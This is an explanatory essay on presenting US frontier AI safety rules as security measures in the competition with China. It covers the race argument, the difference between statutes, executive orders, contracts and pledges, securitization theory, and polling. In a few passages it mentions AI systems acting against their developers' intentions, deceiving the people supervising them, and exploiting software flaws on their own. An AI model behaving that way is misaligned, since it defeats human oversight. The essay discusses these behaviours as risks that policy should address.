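# Presenting frontier AI safety rules as measures to win the competition with China

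## What the strategy is and how to tell a binding rule from a voluntary one

Frontier AI safety rules are requirements on the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it, or to protect it from theft. In the United States, a main argument against writing these rules into law is the race argument, which holds that binding rules on American developers would let Chinese developers overtake them.

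Some people who want frontier AI safety rules have stopped disputing the race argument and now try to use it. They present safety measures as ways to protect the nation or keep its lead over China, which is called security framing. Supporters hope it will help pass laws that could not pass on safety grounds alone. Critics expect dilution, meaning that the reframed measure will be less demanding than the original, with fewer duties, fewer risks covered, weaker enforcement, less openness or an earlier expiry date.

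### The race argument

The Trump administration put this argument at the front of its main AI policy document, the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The longer introduction, reprinted with annotations in *Noteworthy* (2025) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. On the plan's front page, reproduced in the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) identifies China as the rival in this race and says the plan treats AI dominance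 as the foundation of American security.

The plan soon turns to regulation. "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," the administration wrote, and it applied this to both state and federal rules.

In its strongest form, the argument is that advanced AI will give great military and economic power to the country that leads in it, and that China is close enough to take the lead. Every duty on a developer slows it down, because a company that has to wait for a test result releases its model later and learns from its users later. American law does not apply to a laboratory in Hangzhou, so the Chinese competitor avoids these delays. On this view, a company that answers to Beijing builds the dangerous model anyway, and Washington then has neither the lead nor any say over the safeguards.

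Someone can believe AI is extremely dangerous and still accept every step of the race argument, because the more dangerous the technology is, the more it matters who controls it. This makes the argument awkward for advocates of safety bills. They usually offer evidence that models are dangerous, which may be sound without refuting the race argument.

If the US and Chinese governments agreed to slow down together, the premise that only one side bears the burden would no longer hold. But in the autumn of 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

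An ordinary safety bill is vulnerable to the objection that it will help China. It imposes a visible cost on well-known American companies to prevent accidents, and no one sees an accident that was prevented. Opponents can raise the same objection to any duty that takes time or money. House Speaker Mike Johnson did so in September 2026, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said the companies could "self-regulate," but Congress could not impose a moratorium, "because then we will lose our edge to China." Few of the bills then before Congress proposed a moratorium. Johnson's answer treated a halt to development as the danger of legislation, and that fear can easily extend to a testing requirement.

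China is only part of the reason for the deadlock. In the same article, Roll Call also reported a crowded Senate calendar, too little agreement between the parties, and a dispute over preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one. Several of these obstacles would remain without any talk of China.

### One lock, two reasons

The reframing is easiest to see with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

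A safety advocate sees theft of the weights as a safety failure, because the thief can strip out the safeguards and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it, for instance to plan cyberattacks. Someone who worries mainly about China objects that a Chinese company would get for free a model that an American company spent heavily to train. Both want the same security measures: fewer people with access, checks on staff, hardened data centers, and alarms when large file transfers begin. A senator who cares about only one of these reasons can still vote for the measures. The introduction to the administration's plan allows for both reasons, promising to keep advanced technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors."

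Protecting a model from theft does not stop it from behaving badly on its developer's own computers. How much of AI safety a security argument can justify therefore depends heavily on how many safety problems resemble theft.

Security framing can mean arguing that a measure protects the nation or that it helps American firms compete, and people often conflate the two arguments. Both appear in the Action Plan, whose text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The administration makes the first argument in the passage on research into how models work and how to control them, reasoning that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, "where lives are at stake." In the passage on adoption, it observes that hospitals and other large organizations are slow to adopt AI, partly because they distrust it and partly because they lack clear standards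 for managing risk. An advocate of safety standards can use that observation to argue that standards would help American firms sell AI by giving customers more reason to trust it.

The national security and commercial arguments lead to different kinds of rule. If a measure protects the nation, the government has a reason to impose it on a company that objects, and perhaps to keep the details secret. But a skeptic can ask why firms need a law to make them adopt a measure that helps them sell. A decent reply is that one careless company can ruin customers' trust in all of them. Still, the commercial argument leads more naturally to voluntary standards.

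### Who has used it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has offered an unusually explicit version of this strategy. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes his proposal that democracies regulate strongly and "pace the frontier." The United States would also control chip exports, crack down on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and tighten security at its laboratories, to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies." Amodei accepts that the race matters and tries to turn it into a case for regulation, with security measures giving democracies the time that safety rules require.

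Security think tanks and safety groups have also used this language. Michael Depp, who works on AI safety at CNAS, welcomed the Action Plan's proposal that the government test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and wanted it to go further. Safety advocates routinely call for model testing, but these tests would apply to Chinese models and place no burden on American developers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, co-wrote a 2025 strategy paper that classed guarding model weights as nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control.

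Members of both parties in Congress use the strategy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing program in the Energy Department. A memo on their bill, reported in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, lists "weaponization by adversaries" alongside loss of control, meaning harm by an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developers and users. The bill is a mixed case because both senators also talked about jobs and civil liberties. In December 2026, two House Democrats and a Republican were setting up an AI safety caucus that, according to Newsweek, would address the risks while maintaining American competitiveness.

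Not every supporter of safety rules wants this strategy to put oversight in the hands of national security agencies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told an audience in September 2026 that her bill would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety, "out in the open where the public can see it." Roll Call reported that she contrasted this with oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus."

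### The government bodies involved

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, evaluates models and writes guidance. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, and much of its work is secret. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president, and under the Action Plan it had to ask businesses which federal regulations hinder them. Congress writes the statutes, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

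Which of these bodies runs a measure affects who can see it working. Commerce can publish test results fairly freely, while an intelligence agency often cannot. The choice also matters for future law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three most serious frontier bills of December 2026 all put a new regulator in Commerce.

### Four legal instruments

On September 29, 2026, three things happened in Washington that illustrate how much the legal form of a measure matters.

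Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Warner's office said Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner wanted a statute, the strongest of the instruments. Congress can use a statute to impose duties on private companies and fines for violating them, and those duties last until Congress repeals them, a court strikes them down or they expire. Statutes are also the hardest to get, because a bill needs the approval of both chambers and, unless Congress overrides a veto, the president.

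The same day, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and federal agencies have to follow it. It can bind a private company only through a power that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president. A later president can cancel it by signing a new order, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI when he took office in January 2025.

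The leaders of Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising "robust internal controls" and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding," a phrase CBS News used in the headline of *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The accord includes no consequence for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

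So of the day's three measures, the one with legal force told federal agencies which words to use.

The accord has since become slightly firmer. On December 3 the companies and the chairs of a White House task force agreed on deadlines, including the end of the month for hiring the auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists January dates for control standards and board reviews. The deadlines let outsiders see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't give officials any power to penalize a company that hasn't.

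Companies can still feel pressure to keep a voluntary agreement. Two weeks before the signing, Trump had posted that the government already holds "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies," and an executive who reads that may expect to be punished for breaking a promise. But this pressure depends on the mood of whoever holds office, and it creates no legal requirement that a company can look up or a court can enforce.

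Contract and funding conditions fall between a statute and a promise because they bind only those who take the government's money. In the Action Plan, the administration wanted agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias." It also wanted to give less AI-related funding to states with AI laws it considered burdensome. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS said the effect on states would depend on how broadly officials interpreted "AI-related," and he expected the amount of money at stake to grow. A contract condition can hurt a company with large federal contracts as much as a fine would, but a company with no federal business can ignore it.

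A binding rule is a legal duty on an AI developer that someone can enforce with a penalty, a loss of contract or funding, or an order. By this definition, the September accord is not binding, but a contract condition is binding on the companies that sign the contract.

### Six questions for any measure

Whether a measure binds anyone is often hard to tell from its announcement. Six questions help.

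1. **Who owes a duty?** Official texts are full of "must" and "should," often addressed to an agency. AGORA's editors classify the Action Plan as applying mainly to government, and a line that tells CAISI to publish guidelines leaves developers as free as before.
2. **Under what legal instrument?** A statute, an executive order, a contract or funding condition, or a promise.
3. **For which risks?** The main candidates are misuse (harm by people who use an AI system, for example to make a weapon), theft, foreign models, loss of control, and use inside the company. The last is easy to miss. A developer can put a model to work on its own research well before release, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover that period.
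4. **With what penalty?** It need not be a fine. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Axios reported, a developer could not deploy a model until it had complied.
5. **Who can check compliance?** The company itself, an auditor it pays, an independent body or the government. Two of the December 2026 bills rely on independent verifiers, while the third would put government evaluators inside the companies, as Hashim and colleagues describe.
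6. **How easily can it be undone?** This includes undoing it before it starts. Most of the third bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which leaves opponents plenty of time.

As an invented example, developers of frontier models hire specialists every year to try to steal the weights, and fix any weaknesses the specialists find. Here is that rule written as a law and as a pledge.

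| Question | Mandatory version | Voluntary version |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes a duty? | Every company that trains a model above a set amount of computing power | Nobody in law; the signatories have made a promise |
| Legal instrument | Statute | White House pledge |
| Risks | Theft | Theft |
| Penalty | Daily fines, and Commerce can order the model offline | None, apart from bad publicity |
| Who can check? | CAISI inspectors, who publish the result | An auditor who reports to the company |
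| How easily undone? | Congress has to pass another law | The company stops doing it |

The statute and the pledge cover the same risks, and a conscientious company would do the same work under either. The same newspaper headline could also describe both. But a company that skips the yearly test because it costs too much would be fined under the statute, while under the pledge it would just save money.

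Even the mandatory version is narrow. It doesn't cover misuse by paying customers, loss of control, or the developer's in-house use of the model. A fully binding rule can cover only a small part of the problem, so which risks a rule covers and whether it carries penalties are separate questions. A rule can also fall between voluntary and binding. If the Pentagon copied the pledge into its contracts, the companies that sell to it would be obliged to keep the pledge for as long as the contract ran, and the Pentagon could demand to see the auditor's findings.

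Showing that a measure has been diluted also requires answering the six questions for an earlier version and comparing the answers with those for the reframed one, because a rule that was weak from the start has not been diluted.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments about security framing can identify how it might help or backfire, but they can't establish which happened. Surveys and experiments can test whether talk of China changes what ordinary Americans want from AI policy, though respondents don't face the pressures that senators do. Official texts from before and after a reframing show which duties and risks survived but rarely why the others were dropped, since a new administration may have removed a passage it would have disliked however it was framed.

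The histories of particular measures (weight security, DNA screening, model testing, export controls) are better evidence on whether companies ever came under a binding duty. Bills in Congress show what their sponsors thought could win support, and the votes show whether they were right. None of this evidence shows how the same bill would have fared without the China argument. State laws offer the closest comparison, because some states have regulated frontier developers on other grounds. The comparison is rough because state legislatures do not run foreign policy, and their members have less reason to fear being accused of losing a race with China.

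## Arguments for and against presenting safety rules as security measures

Governments usually act faster and more forcefully when they believe the nation is in danger. They can keep their reasons secret, skip public consultation and find money more easily than they could for other causes. People who present AI safety rules as security measures want some of that speed and force, but their critics expect this approach to bring secrecy and haste as well.

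### Securitization theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of this shift, which they called securitization, in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, an issue becomes a security issue only when someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, usually the state, and that the normal rules can't deal with it. The people whose consent matters, such as legislators or voters, must also accept the declaration. If they do, they tolerate measures they would otherwise refuse.

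Suppose a city worries about a chemical plant. Under ordinary law, it sets an emissions limit, and the owner can read it, argue at a hearing that it is too strict, challenge it in court and plan around it for next year. Under a security measure, police who think someone is about to blow up the plant close it that afternoon, and the owner may never see the evidence. Most people would want the city to have both powers. But the closure doesn't settle how to run a chemical plant safely, and it lasts only as long as the scare.

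AI safety advocates mostly want published, lasting duties, similar to an emissions limit. Presenting these duties as security measures means arguing for them in language better suited to a temporary order, such as a police closure.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, applies the theory to AI. It treats warnings of existential risk as bids for attention, authority and resources. It finds that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda better than what governments do next. This limitation matters because Congress has passed many lasting, published statutes on security grounds, including export control and nuclear materials laws. Security language makes exceptional measures easier to justify, but a legislature can still write an ordinary law.

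Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritization for cases where something larger than a state, such as humanity, is under threat. In the 2023 thesis *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Nathan Sears studied attempts to get the great powers to see dangers ranging from the atomic bomb to AI as threats to humanity. Efforts on the ozone hole and biological weapons went fairly well, but the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945 failed. Sears found that such efforts tend to fail when governments come to see the danger as a threat to the nation, because they then protect the nation by competing for the dangerous technology.

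For AI, the worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. If governments see the threat as a Chinese superintelligence, rather than as superintelligence that endangers everyone, the natural response is to build one first instead of all holding back. Sears's pattern is suggestive, but the causation could easily run the other way, because governments that distrust each other will talk about national security and refuse to cooperate whatever words the scientists choose.

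### Reasons to expect the strategy to work

The most direct argument for presenting safety rules as security measures is that the same rules might win more votes, because some lawmakers dismiss anything labeled AI safety but take security seriously. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described the general method in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

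This assumes that opponents won't turn the race argument against the relabeled measure, but they did in May 2026. Trump was due to sign an order creating a voluntary process for checking frontier models before release. The drafters had presented it as a cybersecurity measure and put the NSA in charge of the classified tests. They had also included a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was to take place. He said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead, as Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

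David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had told Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, according to Fortune (2026). However, Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) described the AI companies as broadly supportive of testing.

The race argument is an objection to delay, and the draft order allowed for up to 90 days of government access before a model's release. Presenting the order as a security measure did not shorten that delay. Still, the White House released a version of it on June 2, less than two weeks later. The administration had scrapped President Biden's testing requirement within hours of taking office, but it returned to testing because of cyberattacks. A major reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Security framing probably works best when there is a recent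 and visible security problem.

A second advantage is that security agencies already have staff, budgets and legal powers, while a new AI regulator would need Congress to create all three. Biden's 2023 order could require developers to report their safety test results without a new statute because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply. But the order lasted less than fifteen months, because the next president could cancel it alone. Existing powers were also created for other purposes. Export licensing can keep a chip or a model out of China, but it is poorly suited to making a company check whether its model deceives the people supervising it.

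Congress can also pass security measures as part of larger bills. It passes a defense authorization act every year, and members rarely vote against the whole act because they dislike one provision. A frontier AI bill that could never get floor time alone might pass this way. But the provision has to look like defense policy, which favors duties on the Pentagon and its contractors over duties on every developer. Opponents of regulation can use large bills too. In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into its main budget bill, and supporters warned of losing the race to China without it, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Congress did not enact the ban.

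The best argument for the strategy is that some measures serve both safety and security, so an advocate who cites security is giving a second true reason for them. Securing model weights is one example. Testing whether a model helps people make weapons is another, because generals and safety researchers both want the answer. The two goals overlap less on loss of control, and they can conflict over access. A laboratory that locks everything down against spies may also shut out the independent researchers who could find its safety problems.

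### Which harms count

Critics object that presenting a safety rule as a security measure determines which harms it covers. Security officials look for enemies such as foreign spies, terrorists and criminal hackers. Loss of control over an AI system doesn't involve an enemy, at least at the start, and neither does a hiring system that discriminates or a chatbot that harms a teenager. If drafters keep only the harms that involve an enemy, the rule will omit much of what safety advocates wanted.

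The usual example is the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. A new name alone is weak evidence, since the same officials could run the same tests under either one.

Defenders can answer that losing control of an AI system is itself a national security threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, treats it as one, alongside terrorism and competition between states. The argument is sound, because a country that builds a system powerful enough to defeat armies has reason to fear losing control of it.

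But this answer persuades only officials who expect such systems fairly soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental work, "a distraction." Someone with that view would treat the theft of a model as a crime but dismiss loss of control as science fiction. An advocate can get loss of control into a security bill, as Hawley and Blumenthal did, but it will be among the easier parts to trade away. Domestic harms fare worse, and defenders of the security framing can say at most that other laws should handle them.

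Framing safety rules as security measures can also change how much harm people accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* by comparing AI with early nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed capping the risk from nuclear plants at about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought experts should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which were acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some safety organizations of now making that decision themselves and citing an arms race to justify it.

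The criticism mainly concerns military use of AI, so it applies less directly to a rule about testing models before public release. The history it draws on also gives some support to the other side, because the United States still set public safety standards for civilian reactors during the Cold War arms race, when Starr developed these methods.

### Secrecy and discretion

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that security agencies can classify information, limit who takes part and control how the public hears about a program. Frazier and Rozenshtein found two problems of this kind in the May draft. The NSA's benchmark would be secret, so the public could not see where the government set the threshold. Officials would also help choose the "trusted partners" who got early access to a model, which would let them favor some companies.

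Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, fears that a president could misuse the power to approve model releases. A company loses money while it waits for approval, so officials can ask for almost anything in return. This year they might ask for safeguards against cyberattacks, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with its policies. Loesel's example is China, which began making internet platforms register their algorithms in 2022. It added security assessments for public chatbots in 2023, and regulators then withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics. American officials' restrictions on model releases in 2026 suggest that the worry is plausible.

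Some secrecy is hard to avoid. If an agency discovers that a model can break into hospital networks, publishing the method would help attackers. Frazier and Rozenshtein have a different reason for accepting the draft order's drawbacks. They argue that blocking it would not produce open rules, because companies would still give the government access through private arrangements, on terms that vary from case to case. They quote the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless."

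That is a good argument for preferring the order to nothing, but a less convincing one for preferring it to a statute. Congress could keep the details of dangerous tests secret while publishing who has to take them, how long officials have to respond and where a company can appeal. Those rules lack the strong security justification for secrecy that the test questions have.

### Talk of a race

Security framing may also weaken the case for later rules. An advocate who says that America must protect its lead over China has accepted that the lead is what matters. When a later rule would slow American companies, opponents can quote that argument against it.

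Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised an early version of this concern in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which distinguishes the risks of a real race from the risks of talking about one. Either the race or the talk can lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and the talk can also help start a race. They suggested looking for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

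By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, calling the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction." Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI. Its leaders had not made AGI a national priority and were putting their effort into spreading useful AI through the economy. The two argued that the race was between American companies, which used the threat of China racing to AGI to argue against oversight. In 2024, for example, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a state safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI," according to Transformer.

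China's government does use security language about AI, and Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that it did so to mobilize local governments, companies and the public. Beijing's priorities could also change quickly, and a Chinese company doesn't need a national AGI program to catch up with an American one. The evidence therefore weakens the claim that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence much more than it weakens the claim that strict American rules would help Chinese competitors.

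Abiri challenges that second claim while accepting that national advantage is the goal. Abiri argues that dropping safety rules to win the race makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies down a lot, and if the extra speed brings more security than the lost safeguards would have. Abiri rejects all three premises. For instance, the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a few months of extra speed gained little that would last. But a small gap can also be a reason to avoid slowing down, because a country that is only months ahead can lose its lead to a delay of a few months. Abiri's evidence that regulation can impose little burden comes largely from environmental rules, which differ greatly from holding back a finished model.

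Advocates who want to avoid strengthening the race argument can simply talk about security without talking about a race. Criminals and terrorists also want stolen model weights, and a rule against theft makes sense even if China has no interest in AGI. But these advocates would give up the word that, according to Samm Sacks, gets things done in Washington.

### Racing, deterrence and restraint

This dispute reflects a larger one about what the United States should do if superintelligence really would decide the balance of power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness." Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only to nuclear weapons, and concluded that the United States had to build it first, with much tighter security to stop China from stealing the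 results. The lead was also meant to help with safety, because a lead of a year or two would let the United States pause for some months at the most dangerous stage and make sure the system was under control, while a lead of a month or two would not.

The plan depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety. The Manhattan Project gives some reason to doubt that it would, since the project continued after Germany's bomb program had failed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds two more objections: Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war to stop the project, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home as well as defeat one abroad.

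Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see similar stakes but propose a different policy. They think the major powers will deter each other because any state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage its project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by force. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Their plan also includes nonproliferation (keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and hostile states) and ordinary economic competition. Safety advocates can find a lot to like in the plan because it provides security reasons for protecting weights and for not rushing. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a reply arguing that deterrence will fail because, if the first to deploy wins everything, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can.

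*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the premises of the racing argument are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and governments know this, China has a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. China might instead steal the work and keep pace if its spies can get in, so good security would prevent theft but make an attack more likely. The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, or rivals would have time to respond, and sudden progress is the hardest kind to control. If the project succeeds anyway, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country.

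From this they conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, with the American result first, are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

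(Their printed table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which would make holding back the better choice in every case. This version follows their description.)

Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, about 11 percent. This low threshold depends on scoring being left behind at 0. If Washington considers that outcome a catastrophe and scores it at −50, *p* has to exceed about 86 percent. So two governments in a trust dilemma can still race, because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

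This calculation shows how race rhetoric could do harm. Every claim that China is determined to win lowers *p* in Washington, and American plans for dominance lower it in Beijing. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant complain that its opening line made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails there. This is only one anecdote, but it matches the effect one would expect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

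A rule on securing model weights or screening DNA orders is much narrower than a treaty on superintelligence, and it doesn't commit anyone to racing. The harm comes from the reasons advocates give for the rule, and they can reduce it by presenting American rules as ones China might match and by supporting verification, which would give both governments better grounds for trust.

### Stepping stone or substitute

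Passing a weak measure can reduce demand for a strong one. Lawmakers have limited time for AI, and once they have passed something, they can tell voters they have dealt with the issue. Loesel, for example, opposes mandatory government vetting partly because CAISI already tests models with the companies' consent.

A voluntary program can also lead to a mandatory one. It trains staff, develops tests and gets companies used to outside examination, which makes a later requirement easier to write and harder to call impractical. David Sacks opposed the May order because he expected this progression, but Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the same administration would never accept more than voluntary testing.

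A measure is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it has an expiry date that forces Congress to return to the subject, or if it produces public results that show what is missing. Lawmakers have little reason to revisit a secret program that has no deadline.

### When a weaker rule is worth having

An advocate choosing between the two approaches is trading a better chance of passage against a weaker rule. A rough formula makes the trade easier to see:

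Value = chance of adoption × share of the requirement kept × chance that it lasts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing rule presented as a safety measure has a 5 percent chance of passing, keeps all its requirements and has an 80 percent chance of lasting five years. Its value is 0.05 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.04. Presenting it as a security measure raises the chance of passing to 30 percent but lowers the chance of lasting to 50 percent, because the rule then rests partly on executive power. If *s* is the share of the requirements kept, the value is 0.30 × *s* × 0.5, or 0.15*s*. This is higher than 0.04 when *s* is greater than about 0.27, so with these numbers an advocate could give up almost three quarters of the requirements and still do better with security framing.

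The result changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Assumption changed | Plain framing | Security framing | Share that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.15*s* | 27% |
| Plain rule has a 10% chance of passing | 0.08 | 0.15*s* | 53% |
| Security rule has only a 15% chance of passing | 0.04 | 0.075*s* | 53% |
| Security rule lasts as well as the plain one (80%) | 0.04 | 0.24*s* | 17% |
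| Security rule has a 15% chance of passing and a 25% chance of lasting | 0.04 | 0.0375*s* | More than 100%, so it cannot win |

To choose between a plain safety bill and a security version, an advocate needs to know only how many times likelier the security version is to pass and how many times less likely it is to last, not whether the plain bill's chances are 5 percent or 1 percent. Security framing looks best when the plain bill has almost no chance of passing, which may be why it appeals to people who have watched several plain bills fail.

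The input *s* is the hardest to judge, because counting clauses gives the wrong answer. If the security version of a bill keeps seven of ten duties, but the three it drops deal with loss of control and account for 80 percent of the danger, then *s* is 0.2 and the reframed bill is worse than the original. A version that keeps all ten duties but makes them voluntary, with no penalties, may have an *s* close to zero.

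The formula also treats its inputs as independent, but they are negotiated together. The senator whose vote makes a 30 percent chance of passage possible may be willing to support a version that keeps a third of the rule, but not one that keeps two thirds.

The calculation also omits effects on later laws, which can reverse the result. Suppose there will be another attempt at a plain safety rule in a few years, also worth 0.04. If race rhetoric or a sense that the problem is solved halves that value, security framing has to make up the lost 0.02, and the share of the original rule that must survive for it to break even rises from 27 to 40 percent. If the first measure instead gives the later attempt something to build on and doubles its value, security framing comes out ahead however little of the original rule survives.

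Finally, the formula assumes that a weak rule can do no harm. Loesel fears that such a rule could create a power over model releases that a later president would use to punish companies for their politics. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to subtract its expected harm before comparing the two approaches.

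## Surveys and experiments on how Americans respond to the China argument

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how Americans respond to talk of an AI race with China several years before that talk became a main argument against regulation. Their 2019 report for the Center for the Governance of AI included an experiment in a survey of 2,000 Americans. All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, while the others each read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. The first article quoted a National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

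Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both. Their two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so many people saw no conflict between competing and cooperating.

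The article about staying ahead of China had little effect on respondents' views. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. That effect could be due to chance, because the experiment made six comparisons (three articles and two statements), and the Hawking article made the same claim about war without the same effect. The experiment asked about weapons and cooperation, not about safety rules for companies. Every respondent had read about an arms race first, so the experiment could not show how that idea affects people who haven't heard it.

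An older poll by America's New Majority Project came closer to testing the race argument. The pollsters asked Americans whether they preferred to limit rapid AI development, raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and asked again. Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent but stayed ahead of support for developing AI as quickly as possible, which rose from 19 to 33 percent. The poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, and some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what the pollsters were looking for.

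### Safety against speed

More recent polls have mostly asked people to choose between safety and something else. Gallup did this in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American technological competitiveness. Respondents chose between maintaining the government's safety and security rules, even if that meant slower progress, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The two organizations surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026, but their summary, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), mainly covers use, trust and job training and has no new figure for this choice.

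The polling company Change Research asked voters to choose between "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation," and fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*). Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which wrote and ran its own poll, contrasted government safety review with avoiding new requirements so that American companies could develop AI quickly. The question's introduction mentioned both foreign competitors and national security risks (AIPI, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

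| Poll | Who answered | Chose safety | Chose the alternative | Republicans choosing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
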